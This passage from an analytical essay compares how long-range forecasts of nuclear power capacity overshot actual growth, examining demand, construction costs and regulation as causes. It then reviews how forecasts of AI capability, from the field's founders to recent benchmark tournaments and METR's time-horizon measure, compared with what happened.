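The IEA, which was so pessimistic in 2000, now projects 728 GW in 2050 under existing policies and 784 GW if governments also adopt those they have proposed. The figure in its scenario for net zero emissions has also risen, from 812 GW in the 2021 version to 1,079 GW in the 2025 version. The World Nuclear Association points out that when the world falls behind on a fixed climate target, modellers have to assume more ambitious measures to reach it. The increase in the net-zero figure may therefore partly reflect slow progress, so it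 is not good evidence of growing confidence in nuclear power.

### The "nuclear energy paradox"

Böse, Wimmers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The "Nuclear Energy Paradox"* that these projections form one continuous pattern. They compiled long-term projections from organisations such as the IAEA and the IEA, and from energy-system models such as GCAM and MESSAGE, whose results the IPCC uses. They found that projections of strong growth have recurred since the 1970s while the industry has struggled with costs and technology. The projections often depend on assumptions such as a large fall in construction costs.

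Böse and colleagues explain this by what they call nuclear imaginaries, which are shared visions of how the technology will develop. Modellers who hold such a vision build it into their assumptions about costs and reactor types, the models then project nuclear growth, and the results make the vision look more credible. They add that an imaginary can remain hypothetical for decades without anyone abandoning it. The rapid rise of small modular reactors in the IAEA's low case is at least consistent with this account.

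An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Energy and Climate Scenarios Paradoxically Assume Considerable Nuclear Energy Growth* (von Hirschhausen, Steigerwald and colleagues, 2023), makes stronger claims. It examined the scenarios in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, in which nuclear generation rises on average from 3,000 terawatt-hours a year to over 6,000 in 2050 and more than 12,000 in 2100. The researchers consider this growth incompatible with the economics because, in their view, new nuclear plants have never been competitive and will not become so in the foreseeable future. They attribute the scenarios mainly to the ties between military and civilian nuclear technology and to the industry's interest in its own survival.

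One problem with the argument is that many of the IPCC's scenarios are normative, meaning they show how a climate target could be met. A scenario that has to eliminate emissions by a certain date will include a lot of nuclear power if the alternatives run into limits, even if the modelers doubt that anyone will build the plants. A gap between such a scenario and actual construction may show that the target is hard to meet rather than that a forecast was wrong.

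The other problem is that around 2000 the IEA projected a decline and the IAEA's low case fell below existing capacity, even though the industry wanted to survive then too and the military ties already existed. An interest that never changes cannot explain why projections rise and fall. Imaginaries could in principle explain it, since visions can gain and lose influence, but somebody would have to measure that influence independently of the projections to avoid circularity. A simpler possibility is that forecasters give too much weight to the previous few years. The IAEA's own review notes that the high expectations of 1985 were in line with developments since 1970.

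### Are they predictions at all?

The agencies usually reply to critics that their low and high cases are conditional. The IAEA stated in its 2007 review that its projections "are not forecasts", and it was already printing its current disclaimer in the 2008 and 2010 editions.

The IAEA has not been consistent about this. In 2008, the year of one of these disclaimers, its article on the new edition said the agency "expects" capacity in 2030 to lie between the two cases. Users tend to read the numbers the same way. *Questioning Nuclear Scale-up Propositions* (Böse, Wimmers and colleagues, 2024) argues that exploratory scenarios can influence decision-makers, and that people may use them to promote a technology, whatever their authors intended.

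The IAEA also defends its projections as if they were forecasts. In 2024 it wrote that over the past decade nuclear development "has remained within the range of projections described in prior editions". The table below tests this claim on the editions from 1985 to 2005 that the agency examined in its 2007 review, and on the 2010 edition. Ranges in bold contained the outcome. The last column adds the capacity running when the IAEA made each projection to the capacity then under construction, counting 1 GW per reactor for the editions up to 2005. All figures are in GW.

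| Edition | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | Running plus under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual capacity | 319 | 343 | 350 | 368 | 375 | 383 | 398 | |
| 1985 | 372–400 | 415–518 | 502–702 | | | | | 391 |
| 1990 | | 378 | 404–430 | 450–528 | | | | 392 |
| 1995 | | | 367–375 | | 391–476 | **369–516** | | 382 |
| 2000 | | | | **363–378** | **366–417** | | **300–520** | 385 |
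| 2005 | | | | | 380–395 | | 416–516 | 395 |
| 2010 | | | | | | | 453–550 | 423 |

Actual capacity fell within the projected range in four of the fifteen projections and below the low case in the other eleven. The projections are not independent, because a single event such as Fukushima can make several of them wrong. Still, all four successes come from the 1995 and 2000 editions, when the agency was most pessimistic. The 2024 claim is true of the 2000 edition and appears to be true of the 2017 edition so far, but it is false of the 2005 and 2010 editions.

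More encouragingly, the errors shrank. Fifteen years ahead, the low case was 43% too high in the 1985 edition, 22% in the 1990 edition and less than 5% in the 2005 edition. Critics sometimes make the record look worse than it was. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, cites a 1995 projection of 515 GW for 2015 as an example of the IAEA's optimism, but that was the high case. The outcome was much closer to the low case of 369 GW.

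Because the projections were conditional, a miss in the high case is easier to excuse than a miss in the low case. The low case doesn't depend on ambitious new policies, and in 2010 the IAEA called it "conservative but plausible". Outcomes should rarely fall below a conservative estimate unless conditions get much worse. Conditions did get worse after the 1985 edition, because of Chernobyl, and after the 2010 edition, because of Fukushima. But an estimate that holds only if there is no serious accident for decades is not very conservative.

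No accident on that scale occurred between 1990 and 2005, yet capacity ended up 18% below the 1990 edition's low case. The collapse of the Soviet Union disrupted construction in Eastern Europe, but it explains less than half of the gap. The region was building 31 reactors in 1990, and its capacity grew by only 5 GW over the next fifteen years. Another 26 GW there would have brought the world total to 394 GW, which is still 56 GW below the low case.

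The last column of the table uses the same crude count that would have beaten the forecasters of 1980. In all six editions, the count was closer to the outcome than either the low or the high case for the latest year the table shows for that edition. It ignores policy, prices and national plans. It works as long as closures and abandoned projects roughly cancel out the reactors that companies start later, as they have since about 1980. It would fail badly in a boom.

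At the end of 2024 the count was 441 GW, or 461 GW with the suspended reactors. The IAEA's current range for 2040 is 535 to 692 GW. To reach the bottom of that range, companies would have to start and finish at least 74 GW more than they close or abandon by then. They have not done that over any comparable period since the 1980s.

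## Why did nuclear power fall so far short?

Nuclear power fell short mainly because the world needed far fewer new power plants of any kind than the forecasters of the 1970s expected. Reactors also became much more expensive to build, so utilities chose them for a smaller share of the plants they did order. Regulation, accidents and public opposition made both problems worse, but orders had collapsed before the first major accident.

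### Electricity demand

For about 25 years after the Second World War, forecasters could predict electricity demand by extending past trends. Goodman and Krymm describe how they did this, sometimes adding estimates of economic growth. Forecasters became convinced that industrial countries would use 7 to 8% more electricity every year until at least the end of the century, which would double consumption about every ten years.

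The world had 1,830 GW of generating capacity of all kinds in 1978, according to Krymm and Charpentier. Capacity would have had to grow by 7.5% a year to reach the roughly 9,000 GW that the 1975 projection implied for 2000, but it grew by 2.5% a year. Compounded over 22 years, that difference made the implied capacity nearly three times the actual figure. Krymm and Charpentier still expected between 5,230 and 6,200 GW in 2000, at least 65% more than the world had that year.

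Growth in electricity demand slowed partly because of the oil crisis, the same event that made nuclear power look so attractive. Goodman and Krymm calculated that nuclear fuel would cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 1.6 cents for oil. But expensive oil also gave people a reason to use less energy. Goodman and Krymm recognized this. They noted that economists had measured the response of demand only for small price changes, and that some users might switch from oil to electricity. They had no good estimate of the net effect, and their forecast of total demand ended up very close to the old trend.

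American forecasters made the same mistake about energy in general. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviewed long-range forecasts of US energy use for the year 2000. The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo was 201 exajoules, based on growth of 3.6% a year. Actual use was 103 exajoules. In 1975 one of the forecasters revised the figure to allow for higher prices and new policies, but it was still 67% too high.

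Electricity forecasts extrapolated electricity's share of energy use as well as total energy use. The share of US energy going into power stations had grown by 2.6% a year for decades, and the engineer Chauncey Starr extended that trend to about 50% in 2000. The actual share was 33%. Combined with the official forecast of total energy use, Starr's figure implied that power stations would consume about 100 exajoules, three times the actual amount. The share could not exceed 100%, so its growth had to slow eventually, but Starr did not consider when.

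Better information about prices alone would not have fixed these forecasts. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices for 2000 that were about right but still overestimated energy use by more than 60%. Craig and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes the error to the model's treatment of technology, which left out the efficiency improvements that the economy itself would produce.

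Forecasters could do better by counting what people used electricity for. By the late 1970s nearly every household in California's Sacramento valley had air conditioning, so this source of demand growth was almost exhausted. The California Energy Commission reasoned this way and correctly concluded that growth would slow.

In France, a government commission known as PEON planned the nuclear programme using the rule that electricity demand doubles every decade. Global Chance's *Nuclear Power*, a critical French account, reproduces its forecasts. In 1964 the commission expected France to use 410 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 1985, and in 1973 it still expected 400, but actual use was 303. Its 1973 report also projected 750 TWh for 2000, when France used about 430. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler 2009) reports that the national utility,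 EDF, at first expected demand of 1,000 TWh in 2000, to be supplied by 100 reactors.

Slower growth in electricity demand affects orders for new plants much more than it affects electricity sales. Suppose a utility has 10 GW of plants, expects demand to grow 7% a year, and has ordered enough new plants to cover the next six years, about 5 GW. If growth then falls to 2.5%, those orders will cover sixteen years instead of six. Unless old plants need replacing, the utility can stop ordering for a decade and may want to cancel some existing orders, even if nuclear power is safe, popular and inexpensive.

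### Construction costs

Nuclear plants are cheap to fuel and expensive to build, so their economics depend on the cost of construction and on the interest that builds up before the plant sells any electricity. Analysts often quote the overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it went up in a single night and nobody paid any interest. If a company spends an overnight cost *C* evenly over *T* years and pays interest at a rate *r*, the cost on completion is

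*C*/*T* × [(1 + *r*)^*T* − 1]/*r* × √(1 + *r*)

If each year's money is spent in the middle of the year and interest is 10%, a reactor with an overnight cost (the cost before interest) of $3 billion ends up costing $4.05 billion if construction takes six years, $4.75 billion if it takes nine and $5.6 billion if it takes twelve. At 5%, the six-year and nine-year figures are only about $3.5 billion and $3.8 billion. Slow construction therefore adds more to the cost when interest rates are high, and in the 1970s utilities faced both. Delays near the end add the most, because interest is then due on nearly the whole cost. At 10%, a company that has spent $4 billion on a nearly finished reactor pays another $400 million for each year it waits for permission to switch it on.

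French reactors took 76 months to build on average and American ones 108, according to Grubler. His American figure comes from the data behind Koomey and Hultman's *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (2007). They calculated the cost of electricity as it left the plant for each of 99 American reactors, and argued that cost projections far from the historical median need better justification.

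Even overnight costs, which exclude interest, rose steeply in the US. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) examined them for 107 US plants using the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. Guidelines for estimating nuclear costs typically assume a learning rate of a few per cent. The US rate was −115%, which means that costs more than doubled with each doubling of cumulative capacity and would rise about tenfold over three doublings.

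Eash-Gates and colleagues tested whether costs rose because companies kept switching to new and more expensive designs. They looked separately at the four standard designs that American companies had built in quantity. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

They then broke down the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 for one common type of plant. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of it. Workers also became less productive, installing about 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour of labour in the containment building, the airtight structure around the reactor. In a survey from that period, construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management: missing tools and materials, overcrowded work areas, and conflicting schedules between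 crews from different trades.

Researchers call a negative learning rate "negative learning", a term that suggests companies got worse at building reactors by building them. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, by the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, calls this an extraordinary claim with little support from other fields. The criticism is fair about the cause, because American capacity grew during the same years in which rules multiplied, interest rates rose and projects became larger, and the learning rate cannot separate the effect of experience from the effects of everything else that changed. This matters little for judging the forecasts, which depended on costs staying low as the industry grew, because costs rose whatever the cause.

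### Did costs rise everywhere?

France had the most favourable conditions of any large Western programme. It built 58 pressurised water reactors in standard series, with one utility, one main reactor supplier and stable safety rules. Yet Grubler estimates that the last of them cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first, adjusted for inflation. He inferred this from yearly spending because the government had not published costs for individual reactors. Under his most extreme assumptions, the ratio ranges from 3 to 4.2.

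Grubler blames the French engineers' design changes more than safety requirements. They moved to larger reactors, replaced American components with French ones, and finally introduced an entirely French model, whose four units took 126 months to build on average. EDF had also already ordered more reactors than it needed, so the industry stretched out the last few projects to keep its workforce employed.

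Other researchers think he overstated the increase. Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used newer figures from the French national auditor and found that costs rose less, and that experience lowered them somewhat among reactors of the same size and type. They agree that moving to larger reactors raised costs.

Researchers also disagree about whether the American and French records are typical. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering and colleagues, 2016) collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent trend of rising costs. *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler) objected that overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of what makes reactors risky.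 Koomey and colleagues also argued that the auditor's French figures exclude €10 billion of engineering, labour and other costs. Most importantly, they pointed out that South Korea is the only country in Lovering's data where costs fell in the modern era. The Korean figures come from the national nuclear utility, and no one has independently audited them.

The critics are right that rising costs were normal from the 1970s on. More importantly here, both sides agree that costs depend heavily on each country's institutions and that nuclear power has no single learning rate. Although a forecaster in 1975 could not have known that costs would triple in France, he could have known that nobody had yet shown they would stay flat.

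Goodman and Krymm's calculation left limited room for such an increase. They estimated that a nuclear plant would save $70 a year in fuel per kilowatt compared with an oil-fired plant, and that three or four years of savings would repay the largest difference in building costs they expected, which implies a difference of at most about $280 per kilowatt. Oil was also the easiest competitor to beat. In 1980 Krymm and Charpentier claimed a clear advantage over imported oil but called the comparison with coal "more complex", although they thought nuclear power still had the advantage in most industrial countries.

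### The bandwagon market

American utilities ordered many of their reactors before anyone knew what large reactors would cost. Writers on nuclear history call this rush of orders in the 1960s and early 1970s the bandwagon market. *Technooptimism vs. Realities* (Böse, 2025) argues that promises of falling costs encouraged the orders.

The shortfall began with turnkey contracts, under which a manufacturer sold a complete plant for a fixed price and bore any overrun itself. The price of a turnkey plant could therefore be well below what the plant cost to build. Koomey and colleagues date the American turnkey plants to 1964–1967 and say that utilities later found out "to their chagrin" how little those plants revealed about the cost of bigger ones.

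The 66 reactors running worldwide in 1965 had an average capacity of about 108 megawatts. The 33 that utilities ordered in 1967 averaged 813 megawatts, more than seven times as much. Utilities committed to these larger reactors years before they would know the final cost.

Orders then accelerated. Between 1972 and 1974, utilities around the world ordered 145 reactors totaling 149 GW, far more than the 92 GW that Goodman and Krymm expected to be running at the end of 1975. Because construction took so long, utilities placed most of these orders before the problems with earlier reactors were fully visible. In an industry with two-year construction times, most later buyers would have seen the first overruns before ordering.

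Global Chance counts 138 American reactors that utilities cancelled during planning or construction, compared with 103 in operation. The campaign group WISE says that utilities placed more than 200 orders from the mid-1970s onward and never completed half of them. Its dates must be wrong, since Krymm and Charpentier's table has only 73 orders worldwide from 1975 to 1978, and American utilities ordered very few after that. WISE's dates make it look as if utilities kept ordering reactors after costs had soared, when they had mostly stopped.

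Early cost estimates were low again in the 2000s. WISE (2009) reports a study by the economist Mark Cooper, who examined more than three dozen cost estimates for new American reactors and found that they had quadrupled in less than a decade. He compared this with a sevenfold increase during the bandwagon market. These are increases in estimates rather than final costs, but utilities order plants based on estimates.

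### Regulation, accidents and opposition

Reactor orders had already fallen sharply before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which many people blame for ending the growth of nuclear power. Worldwide orders fell from 52 in 1974 to 32 in 1975, 20 in 1976, 12 in 1977 and nine in 1978. The capacity ordered fell by nearly four-fifths, from 53 GW to about 12 GW. France was ordering five or six reactors a year in the late 1970s, so the market had almost disappeared elsewhere.

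Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Some of the plants cancelled afterwards would have been unnecessary even without the accident, because utilities had ordered them to meet demand that never arrived.

The collapse began in 1975, so the 1979 accident cannot have caused it. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) disagree, arguing that the accident turned public opinion against nuclear power and halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. They may be right that it prevented a recovery, which would be consistent with the order record. The accident also made the remaining projects more expensive. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the productivity of nuclear construction workers dropped suddenly between 1979 and 1980, and longer construction increased interest costs.

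Opposition and regulation are more plausible explanations, because both were growing before 1979. Krymm and Charpentier thought opposition explained the whole fall in orders. They argued that nuclear power was still cheaper than the alternatives, so the causes must be "human and political" rather than economic. They cited a finished plant that its owners were not allowed to operate, almost certainly Zwentendorf in Austria, which voters rejected in a referendum in November 1978.

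Opposition did stop some plants, but Krymm and Charpentier inferred its importance by ruling out economic causes, and they did not check the most important one. They compared the costs of different plants without asking whether utilities needed any of them. A utility with too many plants would not order another one, even if nuclear power was the cheapest source of new electricity.

It is harder to say how much regulation added to costs. In 1988, the US Department of Energy's cost database listed the growth of safety rules, codes and standards first among the reasons for the increase. It also listed rework caused by constantly changing designs, inflexible quality requirements, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale. Regulation at least partly caused most of these, even though no rule required the rework.

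Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about 30% of the increase in the cost of containment buildings between 1976 and 2017 to safety-related interference with construction, such as inspections that held up work. This estimate covers only one building, whose direct costs were 3 to 4% of the total for the plant in 1976 and 1987. Most of the increase also came after 1987, when the manufacturer Westinghouse adopted a new design with a much thicker steel shell, so the estimate does little to explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s.

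The 30% also depends on how the researchers classified the causes. They counted the new design's use of natural air flow for emergency cooling as research and development, although it is a safety feature. They put declining morale and missing tools in another category, but acknowledged that safety rules might have contributed to both indirectly. A critic of regulation could reasonably argue for a higher share.

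Nuclear costs can rise a good deal without strict regulators or effective protest, as they did in France. According to Grubler, there is no documented case in which French regulators acted independently of the government and the nuclear industry between 1970 and 1999, and public opposition had no real effect on the programme. Costs still rose by about 5% a year after inflation in the decade to 1984. But they were rising by 10 to 15% a year in Germany and the United States, and regulation could explain much of that difference.

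### How the forecasters worked

These problems were all known in 1975. Goodman and Krymm listed financing, the risks of running reactors, construction difficulties, shortages of components, licensing, legal challenges and public attitudes. They warned that a realistic forecast needed "much more than" a calculation of the cheapest mix of plants, but still projected 3,600 GW.

Their two cases show how little weight they gave to the list. In the maximum case, which removed the constraints specific to nuclear power, nuclear plants would make up 60% of the world's capacity in 2000. In the reference case, which kept them, the share was close to 40%. Everything on the list together reduced the projection by about a third, from 5,300 to 3,600 GW. Actual nuclear capacity in 2000 was 90% below the reference case.

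Both cases also imply nearly the same total capacity for all power plants, about 9,000 GW. Goodman and Krymm wrote that the oil crisis had made demand much harder to forecast, but they varied only nuclear power's share. Their range therefore included almost no uncertainty about demand, the source of the largest error, though a reader would naturally have taken it as a measure of how uncertain the future was.

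They also started from the cheapest option and adjusted down for everything else. Economists naturally work this way, but a nuclear plant needs a buyer, a lender, a site, a licence and a builder, and lacking any one of them can stop the project. If each of these five conditions independently has an 80% chance of being met, only about a third of the planned plants will get built. In practice, high interest rates or falling demand affected many projects at once, which made widespread failure more likely than if the conditions had been independent.

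More elaborate models did not necessarily help. Craig and colleagues recount how Will Keepin, a visitor at a research institute in Austria, used a hand calculator and a few key assumptions from the institute's multi-million-dollar energy study to reproduce its results almost exactly. The study's model had added very little to the assumptions of the people who built it.

Those people often had a stake in the answer. Craig and colleagues say the US Atomic Energy Commission designed a 1962 report to sell nuclear plants by arguing that demand for electricity would keep growing. In France, every official cost comparison from the 1960s until 1997 found that nuclear power was the cheapest source of steady electricity supply. Grubler notes that members of a small engineering elite ran the ministry, the utility and the atomic energy agency, moved between them, and shared an outlook.

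But forecasters' vested interests are a poor guide to which forecasts were wrong. The 1962 forecast, the only one of US nuclear capacity in 1980 that proved too low, probably comes from the Commission's sales document of that year. The best long-range forecast of total US energy use in 2000 also came from an advocate, Amory Lovins, who wanted to show that the country could manage with much less energy. His total was almost exactly right, but he was badly wrong about the sources, expecting no nuclear power and more than three times the actual share of renewables.

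Experts judged such work according to their sympathies. In a survey of nearly 200 energy specialists, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's analysis an E, the lowest grade, while those with environmental concerns gave it an A−. Vested interests probably did more to protect weak assumptions from criticism than to produce them.

### How much each cause explains

Slow growth in demand contributed to both parts of the error in the 1975 projection, which overestimated the world total and the nuclear share by a factor of about three each. It reduced the total directly. It also limited the nuclear share, because utilities rarely replace a working plant early. Nuclear power could therefore gain share mainly through new capacity, and little was needed.

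A better test is to keep the forecasters' assumption about nuclear power's share of *new* capacity and correct only the growth in total capacity. Goodman and Krymm's figures imply that nuclear plants would make up about 49% of the net increase in the world's generating capacity between 1978 and 2000. The actual increase was 1,335 GW. If nuclear plants had made up 49% of that, the world would have had about 760 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000. Correcting the error in demand alone therefore lowers the projection from 3,600 GW to about 760 GW. Costs, regulation, opposition and all other factors account for the remaining difference between 760 GW and the actual 350 GW.

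The split is rough. It ignores the old plants that utilities replaced, which gave them extra chances to build reactors. The causes also affected each other. For example, expensive reactors raised electricity prices in some places, which reduced demand. But these complications would have to be very large to change the causes' order of importance.

The French case supports the same conclusion. France had cheap construction by Western standards, weak opposition and a determined government, and EDF abandoned none of its orders, according to Global Chance. Nuclear plants came to supply nearly 80% of French electricity, so their share could hardly have been larger. Yet France ended up with 63 GW, far below the 158 GW that the last PEON reports had projected for 2000. Even 63 GW was too much for the French market. EDF exported about a fifth of its nuclear electricity, promoted electric heating,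 and ran its reactors below full output when demand was low.

South Korea and China show that the construction problems were not inevitable either. Both have built reactors faster than the global median since 1990, as has Japan. South Korea and China had fast-growing demand for electricity and a steady series of orders that kept experienced workers employed, which American utilities lacked after 1974. It is less certain that they built cheaply, because there is little independently checked cost data from any of the three countries. Their experience suggests that governments can avoid the worst delays, but it is weak evidence that anyone has reversed the rise in costs.

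The projections failed under a particular set of conditions, and the nuclear record is a weaker guide to forecasts for technologies that do not share them:

- **Extrapolated demand.** Forecasters assumed that exponential growth would continue for 25 years, and did not ask what people would use the electricity for or how they would respond to higher prices.
- **Slow feedback.** Buyers committed themselves to large reactors years before anyone knew what the first ones would cost.
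- **Large projects built on site with borrowed money.** Every delay added interest, and experience at one site did little to reduce costs at the next.
- **Many parties able to stop a project.** Lenders, regulators, courts and voters could each block or delay a plant, while the forecasts started from cost alone.
- **Plans used as evidence.** Forecasters relied on the targets and cost estimates of organisations that wanted to build reactors, and those organisations tended to be wrong in the same direction at the same time.

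## How have forecasts of AI capability turned out?

Forecasters greatly overestimated AI progress in the 1950s and 1960s, but since 2021 they have mostly underestimated it. People who want to discount AI forecasts usually cite the early ones.

### The founders' predictions

Herbert Simon, whose chess prediction was off by almost thirty years, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", and repeated the claim in a 1965 book. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine of that kind around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years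 later than his first guess and still too early.

Muehlhauser (2016) read many of these predictions in their original context to check whether early AI forecasting deserved its reputation. He concluded that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate it. In the same passage as his famous prediction, Simon expected humans to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with people face to face. This softens his economic prediction more than his technical one, since he still thought machines could do the work.

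An even bolder prediction may have been fabricated. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald".

The founders were also more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence by 1992, 32% between 1992 and 2022, and 42% after 2022. According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was about expert systems, which apply specialists' rules to narrow problems.

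The worst early AI predictions came from a handful of prominent enthusiasts, whereas Goodman and Krymm's nuclear projection of 3,600 GW combined the official expectations of dozens of governments. Unlike most of today's forecasters, who start from measured trends, the enthusiasts had almost no data on the rate of progress, so they were guessing how hard the problem was.

### Benchmarks and tournaments since 2021

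In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict how AI models would score on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. One was MATH, a set of problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of the problems. The forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects being forecast, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to the outcomes that occurred.

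| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One unlikely outcome would be weak evidence, but these four were all in the same direction. They are not independent, since one general improvement in language models could have caused them all.

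Participants in the same tournament were too optimistic about energy technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year, the median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The participants underestimated AI but overestimated industrial equipment that companies have to build and pay for, as the nuclear forecasters had, so they were not cautious about technology in general. This is only a handful of questions, but it is direct evidence against the premise that AI forecasts share the errors of nuclear ones.

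An analysis of forecasts on the website Metaculus, published by the funder Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters in a tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. The analyst warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

AI researchers' forecasts were more accurate for a while. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. The writer Scott Alexander checked their predictions about six years later in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* and judged them "just right" overall. After that, AI progressed faster than researchers had predicted. AI Impacts later surveyed 2,778 researchers for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats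 humans at all tasks*, the predicted dates for 21 of 32 tasks had moved earlier in a single year.

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's early forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The first of these forecasts have already proved too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several with the outcomes. Todd, a panel member, forecast a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast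 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. That was well above the panel's average, but models reached 53% a year early.

LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months up to its survey of April and May 2026.

One group's forecasts for 2025 were about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from 421 people who answered an online survey, mostly junior AI professionals. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems. Their forecasts were too low for cybersecurity contests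 (62% forecast, 82% actual) and simple computer use (60%, 72.6%), and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues (88%, 80.9%).

Within this group, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was too small to be statistically significant. The benchmark results therefore don't show that the optimists were right. Predicting next year's scores and predicting when machines will outperform people at everything seem to be separate skills.

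### Mathematics

In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. A few weeks earlier, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million award. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November, and in December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

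Several groups had forecast such results, including the survey respondents and a small crowd on Metaculus that answered the question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024).

| Forecasters | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median | October 2023 | A Millennium-type problem in 27 years, or about 2050 |
| AI researchers, median | December 2024 | About 2054 |
| Metaculus, 17 forecasters | Question opened October 2024 | Median December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030 |
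| Expert panel, median | 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 that AI solves a Millennium problem or helps substantially |

The researchers' median forecast moved four years later between the two surveys, less than two years before the first solution. In 2023 they also thought AI was 22 years from proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. The Metaculus question was stricter because it required the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, which can take years. Even allowing for that, the Metaculus median of 2035 was probably too late.

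Todd had given only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. He writes that he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. On the expert panel, members who gave high probabilities often pointed to a report that Google DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving Navier–Stokes. Members who gave low probabilities mostly did not mention the report or dismissed it as corporate publicity. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

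Some of the largest errors in the modern record are in forecasts of AI's mathematical ability, which were too low, whereas the nuclear projections were too high. Unlike a reactor programme, a proof needs no site, licence or customer. Software can also check proofs written in a formal language, so a model can make thousands of attempts without anyone having to judge each one.

### METR's time horizons

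Benchmarks make poor long-range yardsticks because models eventually score close to 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure without a ceiling in March 2025. It pays skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to their success rates. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the curve has the form

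probability of success = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*]

where *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is much shorter. If *β* is 1, for example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A horizon of an hour doesn't mean that the model works for an hour. It may finish in minutes what takes a person an hour.

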